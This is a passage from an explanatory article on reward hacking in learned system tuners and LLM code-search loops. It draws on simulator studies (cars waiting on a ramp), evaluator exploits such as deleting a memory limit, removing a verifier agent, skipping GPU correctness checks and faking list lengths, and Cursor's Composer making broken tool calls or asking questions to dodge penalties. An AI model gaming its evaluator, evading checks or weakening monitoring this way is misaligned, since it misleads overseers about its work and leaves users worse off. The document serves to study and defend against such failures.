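The reward is a weighted sum of the two terms, with weights that add up to 1. How well the backlog term discourages excessive throttling depends on its weight, as the invented rates below illustrate. Each score is minus the weighted sum of the two percentages. Li and colleagues also rescale the terms, so their weights may not have exactly these effects.

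| State of the line | Backlog rate | Congestion rate | Score, backlog weight 0.1 | Score, backlog weight 0.3 | Score, backlog weight 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10% | 30% | −28 | −24 | −20 |
| Stations stopped | 100% | 0% | −10 | −30 | −50 |
| Whole line slowed | 5% | 10% | −9.5 | −8.5 | −7.5 |

The designers intended stopping the stations to score worse than normal running. It does at weights of 0.3 and above, but at 0.1 it scores better. In Li and colleagues' tests, training was stable at weights of 0.1 and 0.3 and less stable from 0.5 upwards, so the weights that make training most stable may give less protection against throttling.

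The last row shows a flaw that changing the weights cannot fix. Li and colleagues note that heavy throttling can slow the work upstream. If packers slow from 1,000 parcels an hour to 600 and the stations label 570 of them, the backlog rate is only 5 per cent, compared with 10 per cent in normal running, when the stations label 900 out of 1,000. The slower line scores better on both terms even though 330 fewer parcels leave the stations each hour. Tracking the number of parcels labelled per hour would reveal the loss.

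The formula suggests this behaviour, but the results show no sign of it. On average, the best policy throttled 3.18 per cent less than the warehouse's existing control, and it throttled more only when volume was high.

Li and colleagues trained the tuner on past records and estimated its performance from later ones, without testing it live. The estimated long-run value rose by 22.97 per cent, but the estimated immediate reward fell by 114.20 per cent, with results ranging from a fall of 226 per cent to a rise of 17 per cent across five training runs. They explain that the policy gives up immediate reward for later gains. Those gains would have to come quickly, because with the discount factor of 0.6 that they use as an example, the first 15 minutes carry 40 per cent of the total weight.

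The long-run estimate may also be wrong. Rawat tested the same estimation method, fitted Q evaluation, in a simulated market where he knew the true value of six pricing policies. The estimated ranking had a correlation of −0.33 with the true one when the records came from a single existing policy, and 0.70 when they came from seven different past policies. The warehouse estimates are therefore more trustworthy if the old throttling rules varied widely, but a live trial would still have to confirm them.

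## Simulated traffic, epidemic and insulin control: the same flawed reward with stronger agents

Nobody can calculate exactly how well the warehouse tuner would serve its operator, because no formula captures everything the operator wants. In a simulation, researchers can avoid this problem by defining both a true reward, which stands for the intended goal, and a flawed proxy. They train an agent on the proxy alone and score it on both. They can also keep the proxy fixed, make the agent more capable, and see whether the harm grows.

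### Nine flawed rewards in four simulators

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) reports such experiments in four simulators. In the traffic simulator, the agent controls the acceleration of a few self-driving cars among simulated human drivers. In the epidemic simulator, it sees test results and tightens, loosens or keeps social distancing rules. In the insulin simulator, it sets the insulin dose for a patient with type 1 diabetes every five minutes. The fourth is Riverraid, an Atari game in which the player flies a plane over a river and shoots enemies. The first three tasks resemble system tuning because the agent repeatedly adjusts a few settings in response to measurements.

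For each of nine proxies, Pan and colleagues trained agents with neural networks of different sizes. The largest network had 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters (adjustable numbers) as the smallest, depending on the simulator.

| Simulator | Flaw in the proxy | Did the true reward fall as networks grew? |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too little weight on acceleration | No |
| Traffic | Too little weight on lane changes | Yes, suddenly |
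| Traffic | Mean speed instead of commute time | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes, suddenly |
| Epidemic | Too little weight on health | No |
| Epidemic | Political cost left out | Yes, suddenly |
| Insulin | Health risk instead of treatment cost | Yes, without a sudden drop |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting added | No |

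The true reward fell for five of the nine proxies. Changing which quantities the reward measures lowered it in three of four cases, and putting the wrong weight on the right quantities lowered it in one of four. These counts don't show how often real rewards fail, because Pan and colleagues built the flaws on purpose.

### Cars that wait on the ramp

In the clearest case, self-driving cars have to join a busy highway from a ramp. The true reward favours short commutes, but the proxy is the mean speed of all the cars. Agents with small networks merge and slow the highway traffic slightly. Agents with larger networks stop their cars on the ramp and never merge. The highway cars greatly outnumber the ramp cars and no longer have to brake, so the mean speed rises even though the people on the ramp never finish their commutes.

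Suppose 20 cars are on the highway and two are on the ramp. If the two merge, the highway cars average 85 km/h and the merging cars 70, so the mean speed is 83.6. If the two wait, the highway cars average 100, and the mean rises to 90.9 even though it includes two cars at zero. Over a five-kilometre stretch, the mean travel time is 3.6 minutes if the two cars merge, but 8.2 minutes if they wait so long that the trip takes them an hour. A stopped car counts as zero in the mean speed however long it waits, while its travel time can grow without limit.

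Pan and colleagues call this kind of sudden change a phase transition, a capability threshold at which the agent's behaviour changes qualitatively and the true reward drops sharply. They trained a separate agent at each network size, so the change appears between agents rather than within one training run. They did not establish its cause. One plausible explanation is that small steps from merging towards waiting would lower the proxy, because a car that merges slowly holds up the highway more than one that merges at speed. An agent would then discover waiting only if it could find and carry out a very different policy.

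Whatever the cause, tests on weaker agents gave little warning of how stronger ones would behave. Even if a metric withheld from the tuner has stayed steady through several upgrades, an operator cannot safely assume that it will stay steady after the next one.

The epidemic simulator produced a similar jump when the proxy left out political cost. The larger network tightened the rules earlier than the smaller one did, and this kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. The true reward fell because it also included the political cost of imposing strict rules while few people were visibly ill.

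### More training, finer control and better data

Larger networks do not always make agents more capable, so Pan and colleagues also varied three other factors, each in one simulator. In Riverraid, they trained an agent for longer on a proxy that gave too little weight to smooth movement. The proxy and true rewards both rose at first, and then the true reward fell. Larger networks had caused no harm with this kind of flaw, so testing a reward with one kind of increase in capability can miss problems that appear with another.

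In two tests, making the agent more capable lowered the true reward and left the proxy reward roughly constant. In the traffic simulator, the researchers rounded the agent's chosen acceleration to coarser or finer steps, and the true reward was lower with finer steps. In the epidemic simulator, more random testing gave the agent better information about infections, and the true reward fell slightly.

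A learned tuner becomes more capable in similar ways, such as longer training, finer adjustments to a setting or more accurate measurements. This suggests that engineers could make a tuner worse for the operator by improving any of these without fixing a flawed reward.

### What a simulator can establish

All of these results were observed in simulation, where Pan and colleagues could change the agent and keep everything else the same. The operator of a live system usually cannot do this, because the workload changes between versions of the tuner. A simulator also lets a harmful policy run to the end, whereas an operator would have to stop it.

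The simulated people are much simpler than real ones. The human drivers follow a fixed model of how people accelerate and brake, and those stuck on the ramp can't complain. On a real road, people would quickly notice such a failure. Harm in a computer system can be harder to see, as when a database loses transactions only in a crash, so the lack of complaints may be more realistic for some tuners than for traffic.

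Agents can also exploit faults that exist only in the simulator. Some Riverraid agents found a bug that stops the plane at the start of a level while the game keeps running. They earned a high proxy reward for surviving without shooting. A real plane can't do this, so a policy that relied on the bug would fail outside the simulator.

Researchers have to choose which reward to treat as the true one, because a simulation cannot settle that question. In Pan and colleagues' insulin experiment, the proxy is the patient's health risk, and the true reward is the expected cost of treatment for a patient with little money. Larger networks reduced the risk but used more insulin. At the prices used in the experiment, $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, avoiding one visit pays for about 4,200 extra units, yet the larger networks' treatment still cost more overall. Later studies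 of the same simulator treated health as the true reward and cost as the flaw. By that standard, the larger networks' lower health risk would count as an improvement.

### Detecting a harmful policy from its actions

Pan and colleagues also tested whether a detector could identify harmful policies without access to the true reward. They gave it a trusted policy that people had checked and found acceptable, though not the best possible. The detector runs an unknown policy and regularly compares the probabilities that the two policies give each action in the same situation. It uses either the average or the range of the differences as a suspicion score.

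The table gives results for three of the five tasks, using a measure of difference called the Hellinger distance. Each figure is the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen harmful policy as more suspicious than a randomly chosen acceptable one, so guessing would give 50 per cent.

| Task | Harmful / acceptable policies | Average difference | Range of differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway merge, mean speed as reward | 7 / 16 | 55.4% | 71.4% |
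| Road bottleneck, wrong weights | 9 / 3 | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| Epidemic, political cost left out | 6 / 7 | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Every detector scored below 60 per cent on at least one task, and the lowest score was 45 per cent. An operator would also have to choose a detector in advance, without known harmful policies to test it on. The samples were also small. The bottleneck task has 27 pairs, each with one harmful and one acceptable policy, so ranking one pair differently changes the score by almost four percentage points. One of the researchers labelled the policies, and the team left out ambiguous ones, which probably made detection easier than it would be in practice.

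Pan and colleagues suggest using a good detector during training to discourage harmful behaviour, but they warn that the agent would then optimise against the detector, so the detector would have to withstand this optimisation.

### Staying close to a trusted policy

A trusted policy can also limit what the agent learns. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) observe in *Correlated Proxies* that designers choose a proxy because it correlates with the goal under ordinary behaviour. For example, cars usually go faster when commutes are short. The correlation breaks down when the agent reaches situations that ordinary behaviour almost never produces, such as cars waiting indefinitely on a ramp.

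They therefore define reward hacking relative to a trusted policy. The proxy must be positively correlated with the true reward while the trusted policy runs, and hacking occurs if an agent optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the trusted policy. For a learned tuner, the natural trusted policy is the controller it replaces. This definition is much easier to apply than Skalse and colleagues', which compares every pair of policies. But correlation alone does little to prevent hacking. In most of Pan and colleagues' tests, the two rewards were strongly correlated even where hacking occurred.

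Laidlaw and colleagues add a penalty to the proxy for drifting away from the trusted policy. The usual penalty in language-model training compares the two policies' actions, as Pan and colleagues' detectors do. This penalty can fail in the insulin simulator. A policy that gives slightly less insulin than the trusted one at each of the day's 288 decisions differs little in its actions, but the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues instead compare how often each policy visits each combination of situation and action.

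Suppose the new policy visits a combination k times as often as the trusted policy does. The paper's measure, χ², is the average of k − 1 over the new policy's visits, while the more common KL divergence averages the natural logarithm of k. Each visit to a combination that has become 1,000 times more frequent counts as 999 in the χ² average but only 6.9 in the KL average, so χ² much more strongly discourages the new policy from visiting combinations that the trusted policy rarely visits.

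Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

ΔT ≥ (ΔP − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) / r.

Here ΔP and ΔT are the gains in proxy and true reward over the trusted policy, each measured in standard deviations of that reward under the trusted policy. The correlation between the two rewards is r. Suppose r is 0.8 and the proxy rises by one standard deviation. If χ² is 1.44, the true reward must rise by at least 0.35 standard deviations. If χ² is 4, the bound drops to −0.25, so the new policy may be worse than the trusted one.

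An operator could estimate r by recording a held-back metric alongside the reward while the existing controller runs. However, the guarantee covers only policies whose every action is one the trusted policy sometimes takes in the same situation. If the trusted policy is a rule that always responds to the same readings in the same way, a tuner has almost no room to improve on it. Another version of the result compares only the situations visited, but it requires a reward that does not depend on the action.

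The table gives the median true reward over five training runs. Higher (less negative) numbers are better, and the traffic and insulin figures are in thousands.

| Training | Traffic | Epidemic | Insulin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy alone | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| None (the trusted policy) | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Proxy with KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 |
| Proxy with χ² penalty on visits | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
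| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

The penalty on visits prevented reward hacking in all three simulators. It also closed about 85 per cent of the performance gap between the trusted policy and a policy trained on the true reward in traffic and insulin control, but only 11 per cent in the epidemic. The trusted policy for the epidemic imitates strategies that governments used in the pandemic, and the best policy may be too different for an agent to reach while staying close to the trusted one.

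These figures are somewhat optimistic, because Laidlaw and colleagues tried several penalty strengths and reported the one with the highest true reward. An operator would have to choose the strength some other way. However, the χ² penalty on visits worked over a wider range of strengths than penalties on actions did.

### Repairing the reward with comparisons

This kind of penalty leaves the flawed reward unchanged. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) instead corrects the reward by asking which of two runs is better. Its method, Preference-Based Reward Repair, trains an agent on the current reward and compares the agent's runs with those of a reference policy. It then trains a neural network to produce a correction for each step, adds the correction to the original proxy reward, and repeats the process.

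The correction has to make the preferred runs score higher. If G₁ and G₂ are the total corrected rewards of two runs, the method assumes that a judge prefers the first with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(G₁ − G₂)).

Many corrections would fit the same answers, so the method favours small, targeted ones. Where the proxy already ranks a pair of runs correctly, a penalty keeps the correction near zero. Where it ranks a pair wrongly, another penalty favours lowering the worse run's score over raising the better run's. On the highway, this lowers the reward for waiting on the ramp instead of adding reward for copying the reference policy.

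Each round compares every run of the agent with every run of the reference policy.

| Simulator | Runs from each policy | Comparisons per round | Hours of work at one minute each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 19 | 361 | 6 |
| Insulin | 39 | 1,521 | 25 |
| Epidemic | 79 | 6,241 | 104 |

The one-minute figure is an assumption, and probably too low for insulin, where each run covers nearly a week of five-minute readings. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues generated the answers to these comparisons from the true reward, with some random errors, rather than asking people. In a small grid world they also used, performance fell when they made the answers noisier, so that a pair previously judged correctly 90 per cent of the time was judged correctly 75 per cent of the time.

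The repaired rewards produced agents that beat the reference policy in every simulator. In the epidemic and insulin simulators, the method did significantly better in at least one round than every other method that learns from comparisons. Its advantage in traffic was not significant. It also outperformed penalising the agent for straying from the reference policy, even though the researchers used the true reward to choose the best penalty. A randomly initialised reference policy worked about as well as a sensible one, because the method uses the reference policy more as a contrast with the agent's behaviour than as a good example. The original proxy does have to carry some information. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues started from a random reward in the grid world, the repair failed to reach near-optimal performance.

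Using the method on a live system would be harder. The first round requires running an agent trained on the unrepaired reward, and on a real highway that agent would block the ramp while the operator collected the evidence needed for the repair. The operator could instead run the agent on a copy of the system, as Van Aken and colleagues did with the bank's database, but this would work only if the copy reproduced the harm.

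A repaired reward can also fail when a new agent trains on it for longer. In the traffic and epidemic simulators, extra training left performance the same or improved it. In the insulin simulator, performance got worse once training went well beyond the amount used during the repair. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore recommend training any new agent for the same number of steps as the agents used to repair the reward.

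## Language models that write schedulers and kernel settings: exploiting the test harness

The tuners described so far mostly choose numbers, such as a sending rate or a water temperature. In a newer form of tuning, a language model writes part of the system's code or edits its settings. Software called a test harness then runs and scores each proposal, and the scores determine which proposals are kept. Code can improve a system in many more ways than a few numbers can, but it can also interfere with the harness, because the two often run together.

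### Selection without training

*Barbarians at the Gate* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the method as a loop. A researcher supplies a description of the problem, a starting program and an evaluator. In each round, a language model receives some earlier programs and their scores and writes a new version. The evaluator runs this version on recorded workloads, usually in a simulator, and the loop stores it with its score. Most of the experiments used OpenEvolve, an open-source program modelled on Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve.

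The loop changes the store of programs but not the language model's weights. Selecting from that store is enough to produce reward hacking, even if the model has no tendency to look for exploits. Suppose that one proposal in 200 happens to exploit a fault in the evaluator. A run of 100 proposals then has a 39 per cent chance of containing an exploit, and a run of 400 has an 87 per cent chance. If the exploit earns the highest score, the loop keeps it and may show it to the model as an example to build on.

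### A scheduler for cheap, unreliable machines

Cheng and colleagues tried the method on 11 tasks, including repairing faulty readings from network routers and ordering database transactions. It matched or beat the best published algorithm on most of them within hours, and no task cost more than about $20.

One task was to finish a computing job by a deadline as cheaply as possible. Cloud companies sell spare machines, called spot instances, for 60 to 90 per cent less than the normal price, but can take them back at any time. Each move to a new machine adds setup time. The best published policy, Uniform Progress, compares the job's progress with a steady schedule. For example, a ten-hour job with a 20-hour deadline should be 30 per cent done after six hours. If the job falls behind, the policy uses any available spot instance, or a full-price machine if there is none.

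This rule does badly when spot instances disappear quickly. Suppose a job needs 12 minutes of setup on each instance and gets three spot instances that last 15 minutes each. It completes nine minutes of work, but the user pays for 45. Even at a 70 per cent discount, that costs as much as 13.5 minutes at full price. The policy that OpenEvolve found tracks recent availability and, when there is time to spare, waits for a spot instance that looks likely to last.

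In simulation, the new policy improved cost savings by an average of 7 per cent over Uniform Progress, and by up to 16.7 per cent on individual workloads. The evaluator rejected any policy that missed a deadline, so savings could not offset a late job. None of the reward hacks that Cheng and colleagues describe comes from this task.

The 7 per cent gain came from a long search and is not typical. A follow-up paper, *Let the Barbarians In* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025), compared three search programs, each with two language models. Every run had 100 rounds instead of 400, and the researchers repeated each one three times. The published policy, Uniform Progress, had a cost of 101.68 on their scale. GEPA averaged lower costs with both models, at 95.69 and 99.13. The other two programs averaged higher costs than the published policy, at 107.4 and 112.7 for OpenEvolve and 105.0 and 107.2 for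 ShinkaEvolve.

### Five reward hacks

The two papers describe five reward hacks, all observed in tests or simulations.

| Task | What the score rewarded | What the candidate did |
|---|---|---|
| Spreading the parts of one AI model over several GPUs | Even load and a fast algorithm | Gave zero weight to 97 per cent of the parts |
| Placing several AI models on shared GPUs | Low pressure on GPU memory | Deleted the memory limit |
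| Copying data to several cloud regions | Low transfer cost | Left out some of the data |
| Improving a team of language-model agents | Few recorded failures | Removed the agent that checked the work |
| Detecting failures in such a team | Results of a staged evaluation | Bypassed one of the stages |

The first task concerns a mixture-of-experts model, which consists of many smaller networks called experts and uses only a few of them for each piece of text. The algorithm decides how many copies of each expert to make and which GPU (the type of processor that runs most large AI models) holds each copy. If a model had 256 experts, giving zero weight to 97 per cent of them would leave about eight to balance. The load would look even, but the model would lose most of what it had learned. Cheng and colleagues fixed this by requiring at least one copy of every expert.

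In the data-copying task, the program that left out data cut costs by 90 per cent. The best legitimate solution in the first paper cost 31.1 per cent less than sending a separate copy to each destination. A saving so far above the legitimate ones would be a good reason to inspect a program before using it.

These two hacks weaken one of the main arguments for the method. Cheng and colleagues argue that systems research suits automated search because correctness is easy to check, for example by confirming that a load balancer schedules every task or that a router forwards every packet. The checks against these hacks were also easy to write, but somebody had to think of them first, even though the failures were of almost exactly the kinds in those examples. The first hack dropped experts and the second dropped data.

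The fourth hack shows the value of a held-back metric. In this task, agents worked together to write software, and the evaluator's score was 1/(1 + F), where F was the number of failures an automatic annotator found. Some of those failures concerned verification, so they could no longer be recorded once the agent that verified the work was deleted. If a team had six failures and three were in verification, deleting that agent would raise the score from 0.14 to 0.25.

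Cheng and colleagues also measured how often each team completed its programming tasks. The original team succeeded 40 per cent of the time. Two searches with limited freedom to change the team raised this to 47 and 53 per cent. The third search could also change the number and types of agents. It produced a team with no verifier, which succeeded only 30 per cent of the time.

Reward hacking was probably a small share of the failures. A language model helped classify failures in 420 records of the searches. About a third were programs that did not run, and about half were searches that stopped making progress. The remaining sixth covers four kinds of flawed algorithm, including reward hacking. However, this count would exclude any hack the language model failed to recognise.

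The weights in a score can also cause trouble without any exploit. In another task, the program reorders a table so that a language model can reuse more of its earlier work. The first paper gives the score as

0.5 × H + 0.5 × 1/(1 + t),

where H is the share of work reused and t is the program's running time in seconds. Cutting the running time from three seconds to one adds 0.125, enough to justify losing 25 percentage points of reuse. The follow-up gives weights of 0.95 and 0.05, under which the same time saving justifies losing only 1.3 points. Cheng and colleagues report that the winning programs kept reuse at about the level of the published algorithm.

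### Small edits and full rewrites

Cheng and colleagues found that reward hacking was more frequent and subtler when the language model could rewrite a whole file than when it proposed small edits. With small edits, the researcher marks the part of the program that the model may change, and the rest stays fixed. A full rewrite also replaces the fixed parts, including constants and the code that calls the algorithm.

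Deleting the memory limit depended on this freedom. These programs are written in Python, which raises an error when code refers to a variable that does not exist. The rewritten program caught the error and kept running, so the limit no longer applied. If only small edits had been allowed, the variable could have stayed outside the editable part. Similarly, the program that left out data was supposed to change only its route-finding function, but a full rewrite let it change how much data was sent.

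Cheng and colleagues also compare a cap on the number of changed lines to the reinforcement learning penalties that keep a policy close to an earlier one. The comparison is loose because deleting a memory limit may take one line, while a harmless reorganisation can take hundreds. The location of an edit seems to matter more than its size, at least for this kind of hack.

Limiting edits does not prevent every hack. A balancing function could give most experts zero weight without touching any code outside itself, and the edits allowed in the third search included removing the verifier. There is also little evidence on how often hacks occur, since Cheng and colleagues report no counts for the two kinds of editing. They recommend starting with small edits and allowing full rewrites only when the search needs more variety, after removing any code that does not need to change.

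### When speed itself is the score

In the expert-balancing task, the algorithm's running time was part of the score. The original public program took 540 milliseconds to rebalance the experts, and a private version from an AI company took 19.6. OpenEvolve found a version that took 3.7 milliseconds. Timings depend on the hardware and on what else is running, so Cheng and colleagues isolated their experiments to avoid interference.

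Generated GPU code can also appear faster than it is if the harness times it incorrectly. A program starts a calculation by sending the GPU a request, which usually returns before the calculation is done. If the calculation takes 2 milliseconds and sending the request takes 0.02, a harness that stops its clock when the request returns will record a 100-fold speed-up, even though the GPU works no faster.

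The correctness check can fail too. If the harness calculates the right answer first and then releases the memory that held it, the generated program may receive the same memory for its output, with the old answer still in it. A program that calculates nothing would then appear both correct and extremely fast.

Sakana AI, a Japanese company, announced that its AI CUDA Engineer, which combines a language model with selection to write GPU code, made common operations 10 to 100 times faster. In February 2025, after outsiders tested the code, the company acknowledged that the system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code that let some programs avoid the correctness check, and said it would revise its results. More accurate timing would not fix a claim like this, because a speed-up is meaningless if the program skips the calculation.

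### TuneAgent and kernels that do not start

In *TuneAgent*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a language model to configure the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel has more than 18,000 options, and an invalid combination can stop it from compiling or starting.

The reward has three parts. The format reward is 1 if the model's answer has the required structure. The validity reward is 1 if a change follows the rules for that type of option, such as choosing exactly one of several alternatives. The performance reward is meant to reflect speed, but rebuilding and testing a kernel after every change would take too long, so another language model estimates the effect of each change during training. Lin and colleagues then measured the finished configurations with UnixBench, a standard set of speed tests, and counted how many of the kernels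 compiled and started.

| Rewards used in training | UnixBench score | Valid kernels |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 619.6 | 58.4% |
| Format | 643.8 | 62.2% |
| Format and performance | 654.3 | 63.3% |
| Format and validity | 644.4 | 78.7% |
| All three | 662.2 | 93.8% |

Without the validity reward, the share of valid kernels fell from 93.8 to 63.3 per cent, while the UnixBench speed score fell by only about 1 per cent. An operator who looked only at that score would hardly notice the rise in failures. The scores probably leave out kernels that never started, since those cannot run a benchmark. If every failed kernel counted as zero, the score would be about 621 with all three rewards and 414 without the validity reward, both below the default kernel's 627.2.

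This is weaker evidence of reward hacking than it appears. The original model already produced invalid kernels 41.6 per cent of the time, and adding the performance reward to the format reward slightly improved validity. The model therefore mostly failed to learn a requirement that its reward left out, rather than learning to break kernels in exchange for speed. Adding the performance reward to the other two also raised validity by 15 percentage points, so the rewards interact in ways that the table alone does not explain.

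The performance reward does have a feature that a model could exploit. It is

Σ gᵢ × (1 + λᵢ × cᵢ),

where gᵢ is the estimated relative gain from change i, cᵢ is the change's complexity as a share of the maximum, and λᵢ sets how much complexity counts. The formula adds up the gains from separate changes. Ignoring complexity, ten changes with an estimated gain of 1 per cent each earn 0.10, while one change with a gain of 6 per cent earns 0.06. If all ten changes relieve the same bottleneck, their real combined gain could be far below 10 per cent. A model could therefore earn more by making many overlapping changes, or changes that merely look useful to the judge. This is an inference from the formula, and the measured improvement over the default kernel, 5.6 per cent on UnixBench, shows that training on the estimates did produce real gains.

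Compiling and starting are also a low standard for a usable kernel. Lin and colleagues report that the model sometimes disabled file locking before it had learned to give structured answers. File locking helps stop programs from overwriting each other's changes. A kernel without it can still start, so it could pass the validity test and later damage data. As with the database durability settings, a short speed test would be unlikely to reveal the problem.

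### Why code can reach the measurement

Protecting the evaluator's code is not enough to prevent reward hacking. Bäuerle, Connors and colleagues (2026), in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, studied 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 experiments with AlphaEvolve over three months. The users were solving mathematical problems rather than tuning systems, but the loop is the same. Each user supplies a problem description, a starting program and an evaluation function that AlphaEvolve cannot modify. Candidate programs still sometimes got undeservedly high scores by returning an unexpected type of object.

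One problem in the study is to find how many equal spheres can touch a central sphere without overlapping. A hypothetical evaluation function could count the spheres by taking the length of the returned list. But Python lets a program define its own list type and set the length it reports. A candidate program could therefore return ten valid positions in a list that reports a length of 1,000, and the unmodified evaluation function would give it the wrong score.

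Bäuerle and colleagues' interface lets users test an experiment to catch problems before starting a search that may take days. A separate language-model agent checks the set-up for known patterns of reward hacking. After the search, users have to check the results, because some apparent progress comes from exploits and some from chance.

A tuner that sets numeric knobs usually can't interfere with its evaluator. BCOOLER, the cooling tuner, sends 12 values to the plant. The plant's software treats each one as a machine setting, so no choice of flow rate can change how the software adds up energy use. Generated code can define new types of object, catch errors and use memory, and it can affect the evaluator through any of these if both run in the same process.

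Extra freedom is risky partly because, under Skalse and colleagues' definition of hackability, adding policies can make an unhackable proxy hackable but never the reverse. An evaluator that is safe for a tuner with six permitted settings may therefore be unsafe for a model that can write any program.

The number of possible actions is only a rough guide to this risk. Forty numeric knobs allow an enormous number of combinations, possibly without any of them affecting the measurement. But a single timeout can distort the measurement if it removes slow requests from the latency sample. Kernel settings fall somewhere between numeric knobs and code. TuneAgent can adjust the options of ftrace, a tool that records what the kernel is doing. Turning off some of these options could make the kernel slightly faster but remove records that an operator would need to investigate a fault. Lin and colleagues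 do not report such a case, but a model could weaken monitoring this way without writing any code.

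## A coding assistant retrained every few hours on its users' reactions

Cursor, the maker of a code editor with built-in AI, scores one of its language models by how users react to it and retrains the model on those scores several times a day. Its engineers have reported two ways the model learned to avoid low scores without doing better work. These are among the few published cases of reward hacking observed in a live product.

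### From a user's reaction to a new release

The model, called Composer, carries out programming requests. It reads files, runs commands and edits code by issuing structured instructions known as tool calls. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe how Cursor retrains it:

1. Users work with the current version, or checkpoint, and Cursor's software records how they respond.
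2. Cursor turns billions of tokens (words and pieces of words) from these sessions into rewards.
3. The training algorithm adjusts all the model's weights in the direction that the rewards suggest.
4. Cursor runs the new version through a set of tests, including its own benchmark, CursorBench, to look for significant regressions.
5. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new version.

The whole retraining cycle takes about five hours. Each update can change anything about how Composer behaves, whereas a database tuner can change only the settings its operator gives it.

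The retraining cycle is short because the algorithm should learn from the responses of the version it is updating, and each update makes earlier responses outdated. Jackson and colleagues warn that training on an older version's responses would raise the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps.

Composer trains in simulated coding sessions before it reaches users. Jackson and colleagues find it much easier to simulate a computer than the person using it, and live training removes the need to simulate either. But live data are noisier. In Sequoia Capital's interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which supplies infrastructure for the training, explains that a simulation can run the same task 16 or 128 times and compare the outcomes. With a live user, the model gets only one attempt, and if it goes wrong, a customer gets the bad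 result. Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, adds that the model must already be good when live training starts, because people would not use a bad one or give it feedback.

### The company's own results

Cursor ran an A/B test of Composer 1.5, giving different versions to different groups of users. Jackson and colleagues report three changes.

| Measurement | Change |
|---|---|
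| Edits that stay in the user's code | +2.28% |
| Dissatisfied follow-up messages | −3.13% |
| Latency | −10.3% |

These are Cursor's own figures, given without sample sizes, margins of error or starting rates. Cursor does not say whether the reward includes any of the three measures. Cassano says only that the company looks for signs that a user was "happy or sad" about a response, and he declined to describe the reward in more detail. If kept edits count towards the reward, the first row shows that training raised what it was rewarded for raising, much as Pensieve's early tests did for video, and is weaker evidence that users were better off.

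### Broken tool calls on difficult tasks

Cursor originally discarded any training example that contained an invalid tool call. Its Composer model then learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the negative reward. The hypothetical web service had the same flaw, because its latency figures excluded rejected requests.

Ordinary updates could produce the broken calls without any intention, although Jackson and colleagues describe them as deliberate. Suppose that on one kind of difficult task, Composer attempts an edit 95 per cent of the time and makes a broken call the other 5 per cent. Most of the edits fail, so each update makes editing less likely. Cursor has discarded the broken calls, so they have no direct effect on the update. But the probabilities must add up to one, so broken calls become more common even though no update rewarded them.

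Users who received these broken calls may well have been annoyed, but the pipeline discarded those examples, so their reactions could not correct the model. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping broken calls in the data as negative examples. Jackson and colleagues do not say how they discovered the problem.

### Questions in place of risky edits

Part of Composer's reward depends on the edits it makes. At one point the model began to ask clarifying questions when an edit looked risky, because it received no penalty for code it had not written. This was harder to judge than the broken calls, because Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous and not to edit too eagerly.

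The team noticed the problem through monitoring. Jackson and colleagues published a chart of the percentage of edits over time, and say the editing rate would have fallen steeply if they had left the reward alone. They changed the reward function to stabilise the rate, but have not published the old or new formula.

A measure of edit quality could improve even as the model avoided hard edits by asking questions. Suppose Composer handles 100 requests, of which 60 are easy and 40 are hard, and users keep 90 per cent of the easy edits and 40 per cent of the hard ones, or 70 edits in total. If the model replaces half the hard edits with questions, users keep 62 edits out of 80. The share kept rises from 70 to 77.5 per cent, but users get eight fewer useful edits. Nobody has reported that Cursor's 2.28 per cent gain arose this way, but knowing how often Composer makes edits would help outsiders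 interpret it.

Tests before each release could also miss small declines. If every release cut the editing rate by 0.5 per cent and Cursor shipped four a day, the rate would fall by about a quarter in two weeks. A test that compared each version only with the one before it might mistake each drop for noise. A model that had stopped editing altogether could do well on one test listed in the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (Cursor Research Team, 2026), which checks whether the model refrains from editing when a user has only asked a question. The report lists another test of how the model handles ambiguous requests.

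### When it pays to do nothing

Both hacks follow from the value that the reward gives to doing nothing. Suppose a good edit earns a, a bad one costs b, and making no edit earns zero. If an edit has probability p of being good, its expected reward is

p × a − (1 − p) × b = p × (a + b) − b.

This is positive only when p is greater than b/(a + b). Below that threshold, a model that maximises its reward should abstain.

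Cursor has used this calculation on purpose. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next change and displays it as a suggestion. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) gives an example with a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and zero for showing nothing. With these rewards, showing a suggestion is better than showing nothing only if its chance of acceptance is above 0.25/(0.75 + 0.25), or 25 per cent. The average reward is 0.15 for a suggestion with a 40 per cent chance of acceptance and −0.15 for one with a 10 per cent chance. The real reward is more complicated and also depends on the suggestion's size.

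Tab should often make no suggestion, because unwanted suggestions distract people. The retrained model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate, so the number of accepted suggestions stayed about the same (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, and Cursor needs 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect data for the next update.

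A Composer user, by contrast, has asked for a change and gets nothing if the model abstains. With Tab's example values, the model would decline any task with a 20 per cent chance of success, even if the user would happily have let it try.

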